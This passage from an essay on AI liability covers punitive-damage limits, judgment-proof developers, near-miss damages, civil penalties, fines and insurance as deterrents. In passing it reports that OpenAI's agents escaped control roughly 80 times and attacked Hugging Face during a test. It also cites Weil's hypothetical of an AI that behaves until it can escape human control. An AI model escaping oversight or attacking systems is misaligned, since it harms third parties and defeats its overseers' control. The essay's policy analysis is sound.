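The US Constitution limits the punitive damages a jury can award. In the leading case, *State Farm Mut. Automobile Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003), a couple had won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages from their insurer. The U.S. Supreme Court found the punitive award excessive. It declined to set a fixed maximum, but said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional.

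At a nine-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, the defendant pays ten times the harm in total. Under the H/p rule, that is enough only if the chance of having to pay is at least 10%. At 5%, the company would expect to pay for only half of the harm it causes.

The Court added that when compensation is already substantial, punitive damages equal to it may be the most the Constitution allows. The defendant then pays twice the harm, which offsets the chance of escaping liability only if the defendant has at least a 50% chance of having to pay. The developer in the monitoring example would need to pay $30 million in punitive damages on top of $10 million in compensation, and a court might well reject that three-to-one ratio. The Tesla verdict's ratio is about 1.6 to one if a court counts the victims' whole loss, or 4.7 to one if it counts only Tesla's share.

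Utah's highest court had made an argument close to the economists', reasoning that State Farm would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases. Taken literally, the H/p rule would turn the couple's $1 million into $50 billion. The Supreme Court replied that this argument, like the company's wealth, had little to do with the harm the couple had suffered. But it said higher ratios might be allowed when an injury is hard to detect, or when an especially egregious act causes only a small economic loss. That might help some victims of AI agents, though the case of the reporter's eggs would require a ratio of 999 to one.

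### Does it matter that the company is rich?

In the economists' model, the size of the penalty needed doesn't depend on the company's wealth. A developer worth $1 trillion and one worth $100 million would each spend $5 million to avoid an expected payment of $10 million, because each would end up $5 million better off. *Punitive Damages and the Rule of Law* concludes that a defendant's wealth is irrelevant to deterrence. A fine can therefore be large enough even if, as people often complain, it amounts to a few hours of revenue. Whether it is large enough depends on how much the company gained from its conduct and how likely it was to be caught.

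But the model leaves out some important factors for AI companies, including the reward for speed. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $500 million by skipping a month of safety tests, and that skipping them creates $100 million of expected harm. Even if it expects to pay the full $100 million, the developer will still skip the tests, and under the standard rule, this is the right decision.

However, much of that $500 million may be sales that competitors would otherwise have made, and moving sales from one company to another does little for society. If only $50 million of it is new value, the tests are worth doing, but the developer will do them only if it expects a penalty above $500 million, five times the harm. LawAI describes a related gap, in which one laboratory's progress makes its rivals hurry but courts cannot sensibly hold it liable for the harm those rivals do.

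Another problem is that managers make the decisions but shareholders pay the damages. An executive who skips the tests may collect a bonus this year and leave before any court rules. The board of a very large company might not hear about a $10 million payment, while a founder who owns most of a small firm would notice a much smaller one.

Both problems tend to be worse at large, fast-growing companies, though neither is strictly about wealth. In another way, wealth makes deterrence work better, because a company cannot lose more than it has and a richer company has more to lose.

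### Harms larger than the company

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it cost only $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company could never pay for most of the damage.

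Even the largest AI developers could be judgment-proof in this sense. Suppose a company worth $500 billion releases a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $500 million. It won't pay $1 billion to remove the risk, even though that would spare everyone else $5 billion in expected harm.

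Shavell finds that this problem affects negligence less than strict liability. Suppose the company could halve the risk for $300 million. Under strict liability, this would reduce its expected loss by only $250 million, so the company would not do it. Under negligence, if courts required the precaution, taking it would free the company from the whole $500 million. Negligence therefore has an advantage in the cases that most worry supporters of strict liability, though this advantage depends on courts knowing which precaution to require.

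Shavell (2005) also considers requiring people to have a minimum amount of assets before they engage in a dangerous activity. That could keep out an anonymous operator with $15,000. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, so a requirement high enough to cover one would in effect ban the riskiest systems.

### Charging for near misses

If nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, courts could make companies pay for the risk earlier. Weil, who wants strict liability for advanced AI, also proposes punitive damages for accidents that could easily have been much worse.

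Suppose an agent has a one-in-100 chance of wiping a hospital's records, which would cost $20 million, and a one-in-a-million chance of a similar failure that would kill a million people. The second risk amounts to one expected death, and American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. Weil would add punitive damages for this risk to the award in the hospital's case. Because that case arises only once in 100 times, the punitive damages would have to be $1 billion for the developer to expect to pay $10 million. This is the H/p rule again, with p now the chance that the danger shows up in an accident a court can deal with.

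In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil said that current insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. He would start by treating harms above that level as uninsurable and would let a developer raise the limit by showing that it had bought more cover. Ordinary damages would apply to harms below the limit.

American law does not currently allow most of this. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the hospital's award would have a ratio of 50 to one. In 1993 the Supreme Court did uphold punitive damages of 526 times the actual loss, but the claimant in that case could have lost far more if the defendant's scheme had worked. The award was about ten times that potential loss. The potential loss was also the claimant's own, whereas *State Farm* forbids courts to use punitive damages to decide other people's hypothetical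 claims, which would include those of the million people who did not die.

Another problem is that experts disagree enormously about how likely an AI catastrophe is. If the jury thought the chance of a million deaths was one in a billion, the hospital's punitive damages would fall from $1 billion to $1 million. Weil told Filan that juries need only be roughly right on average, since developers respond to the payment they expect. That is correct if the juries' errors cancel out, but nobody has a record of catastrophes to check their estimates against.

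Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil concedes this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and would concentrate punitive damages on accidents whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely. Some dangers may come without warning. In an essay for Noema, Weil describes an AI system that does what its users want until it detects a chance to escape human control. Such a system would cause no near misses, so courts would have no earlier accident for which to award punitive damages.

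Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. The best argument for Weil's view is that regulators don't yet know which precautions make advanced AI safe, while liability gives developers a reason to find out. This is persuasive for agents that often cause small accidents, but for a danger that appears only once, somebody has to inspect the system before its release.

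### What real penalties amount to

OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion from July to September 2026, or about $109 million a day. The table compares each penalty with that figure, except Facebook's, which it compares with Facebook's 2018 revenue.

| Penalty | Amount | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for 80 violations by one defendant | $200,000 | Under 3 minutes |
| Maximum for one violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 13 minutes |
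| EU maximum, based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue | About $390 million | Under 4 days |
| California's maximum for a million violations | $2.5 billion | 23 days |
| Facebook's 2019 privacy fine | $5 billion | 33 days |

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that, for instance, fails to report a critical safety incident or breaks its own published safety framework. Suppose a developer avoids losing $5 million in business by hiding an incident. Even if it were certain to pay the full $1 million, it would still profit from hiding the incident, unless the state could prove at least five violations or the cover-up led to other costs.

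The EU's maximum fine grows with a company but lags behind its current revenue, because the AI Act's 3% limit applies to turnover in the previous financial year. OpenAI's revenue in 2025, for example, was about $13 billion, far below its current rate. A slow court case also makes a penalty smaller relative to a growing company's revenue. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was slightly more than its revenue in the quarter when it agreed to pay, but only about eight days' revenue a year later.

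OpenAI is also losing money, so any fine would come out of what investors have put in. A large fine may therefore hurt the company more than the table suggests, particularly if it needs to raise more money.

### How courts count violations

California is seeking $2,500 per violation, Xinhua reported, so the amount each defendant could owe depends only on how many violations are counted. Eighty violations, roughly one for each time OpenAI says it lost control of its agents, would come to $200,000, while a million would come to $2.5 billion.

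The statute doesn't define a violation, so judges decide case by case. The best guide is the California Court of Appeal's decision in *California v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022). Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, had misled doctors and patients for 17 years about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge counted every misleading instruction leaflet and marketing communication as a violation and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each, half the maximum. The appeal court put the count at 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the state's false advertising law (McConnell, 2022).

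The penalty totaled nearly $344 million. Ethicon argued for counting violations by the day, which at $1,250 a day would have come to less than $8 million even over all 17 years. The appeal court accepted the judge's method but cut the total to about $302 million, because the state had not proved what Ethicon's staff said in thousands of conversations.

Courts won't accept every large count of violations. In 1979 prosecutors wanted to count every newspaper copy that carried an estate agent's misleading advertisement. Counting copies of the Los Angeles Times alone would have brought the penalty to more than $2.5 billion, which a California court held would be unconstitutional. The court suggested counting the people who had read the advertisement or responded to it. Ethicon lost its argument partly because it had aimed its materials at particular doctors and patients.

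A blog post in which OpenAI assures the public that its tests are safe looks more like the newspaper advertisement. A penalty of $2,500 for each of the company's 1.2 billion weekly users would total $3 trillion, which no court would approve. Safety assurances that OpenAI sent to individual business customers would be closer to Ethicon's brochures. If the court counted lost agents instead of misleading statements, the total could be very small.

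The judge can also consider the defendant's net worth. When setting Ethicon's penalty, the trial judge mentioned that it was less than 1% of Johnson & Johnson's $70.4 billion net worth. Wealth is therefore relevant to a civil penalty under California law, though not in the standard economic model.

### What Facebook did after paying $5 billion

In July 2019 Facebook, now called Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the Federal Trade Commission's claim that it had broken an earlier privacy order. The penalty was by far the largest any company had faced over privacy, and equal to about 9% of Facebook's revenue for the previous year. When news of the amount leaked, the share price rose by almost 2%. Facebook had already told investors to expect a penalty of up to $5 billion, so they may have been relieved that it was no worse. The company's revenue grew by 27% in 2019.

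Rohit Chopra, one of the two commissioners who voted against the settlement, objected that Facebook might have gained more from its violations than it paid, and that the deal left its business model intact. Nobody has reliably measured the harm to users, so the H/p rule cannot show whether $5 billion was enough.

The settlement also included a new 20-year order that required Facebook to review the privacy risks of new products, set up an independent privacy committee on its board and let an outside assessor check its work. Meta says it has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. It would have spent some of that anyway, but if the figure is roughly right, obeying the order has cost more than the fine.

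In 2023 the commission accused Meta of failing to follow the order fully and of misleading parents about a messaging app for children. Meta denied the accusations.

### Sanctions that a company cannot simply pay

A company cannot simply pay to keep violating an injunction, because the judge can keep raising the penalty until it complies. For an AI developer, an order to delay a major model could easily cost more than any fine in the table, and an order to install monitors would protect the next victim regardless of what it cost the company. But the judge has to know what to order, and somebody has to check that the company obeys.

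The amount a company must disgorge rises with its profits, but disgorgement alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose a company earns $50 million from an unlawful practice and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught. If a court takes only the $50 million, the company keeps $37.5 million on average and never does worse than break even. Disgorgement would deter OpenAI's testing even less, because the attack on Hugging Face earned the company nothing. To obtain disgorgement, California would have to link some of OpenAI's revenue to the company's allegedly misleading statements.

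A court or agency can also take away a company's product. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition algorithms it had built with customers' photos. A developer that had spent $1 billion training a model would dread such an order. But deletion makes most sense when the training itself was unlawful, so it fits less well when the harm came later, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

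In Italy, OpenAI faced both the loss of a market and a fine, which allows a direct comparison. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. Within a month, OpenAI had added clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check, and the authority let ChatGPT return. The authority did not impose its €15 million fine until December 2024, and OpenAI challenged it in court.

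A ban like Italy's can change a company's conduct quickly, as California's freeway order changed Waymo's, but only if officials are willing to use it. Suppose losing a market would cost a developer $10 billion, but regulators would impose a ban in only one case in 1,000. The developer's expected cost is then $10 million. A ban also hurts customers who did nothing wrong, so officials may be more willing to impose a smaller sanction, which could make it a better deterrent.

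Personal liability applies to managers, who don't pay the company's fines themselves. Under the 2019 order, Mark Zuckerberg had to certify Facebook's compliance personally, and a false certificate could bring civil or criminal penalties. The commission went further in its 2023 order against the alcohol delivery service Drizly, which had suffered a data breach. That order also covers companies that Drizly's chief executive, James Cory Rellas, runs in the future. Any that hold data on more than 25,000 people must have a security programme.

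Executives can often pass on the financial cost, because their companies may pay their legal bills and insurers may cover settlements. Meta's shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers to recover the cost of the privacy scandal. They settled during the trial in July 2025 for $190 million, less than 4% of the company's fine. A prison sentence is harder to pass on, but prosecutors seldom obtain one. Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, got probation after a jury convicted him of covering up a data breach.

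### Does insurance make companies careless?

Insurance can weaken deterrence, since a company has less reason to avoid a harm that someone else will pay for. It can also strengthen deterrence if the insurer inspects the company and charges more for carelessness. Shavell's 1986 paper shows that the result depends on what the insurer can see. A nuclear operator will probably install a safety device if its insurer can cheaply check for one, but it has less reason to train its staff well if the insurer can't tell how well they are trained.

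An AI insurer can check fairly easily whether a company keeps logs or requires human approval before an agent deletes anything. Judging whether a new model will try to escape from a test is much harder, even for its developer. Insurers are therefore likely to be better at monitoring the businesses that use agents than at monitoring the laboratories that build the most advanced ones.

Some insurers have taken on these risks. The German reinsurer Munich Re has covered failures of AI systems since 2018, and newer firms such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sell cover alongside technical assessments. The largest developers are harder to insure. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. That is less than three days of OpenAI's current revenue.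 The company had also discussed setting aside investors' money to insure itself, in which case no outside insurer would inspect the company.

Other insurers have been moving away from covering AI. In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. From January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, offered insurers an optional exclusion for generative AI. Insurers mainly fear many claims at once. They can spread the cost of unrelated accidents, but one faulty update to a popular model could harm thousands of customers on the same day.

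A rich company that loses its insurance has to bear its own losses, so it may become more careful. A small firm might become less careful. If it has $200,000 and its agent could do $5 million of damage, it has little to lose beyond the $200,000, and no insurer checks its precautions or pays its victims. Such a firm may not want insurance unless it is required to buy it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victim.

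This is the main argument for making insurance compulsory. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil now favours insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, together with strict liability and punitive damages. These measures would not work well together in California, which does not let insurers cover punitive damages. A compulsory policy there would pay for the hospital's lost records but not for the punitive damages that reflect the larger risk.

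Nuclear power shows how compulsory insurance could work when no single insurer wants the whole risk. American operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more, all of them contribute. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety, and an industry body inspects their plants. The largest AI developers could form a similar pool. However, the law also caps nuclear operators' total liability, which weakens their incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

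Someone who will never sue over a harm as small as the unauthorised egg purchase gains little from the defendant being well insured. Haykel suggests that a no-fault fund could pay such victims quickly. To deter companies as well, the fund would have to charge more to those whose agents repeatedly cause claims.
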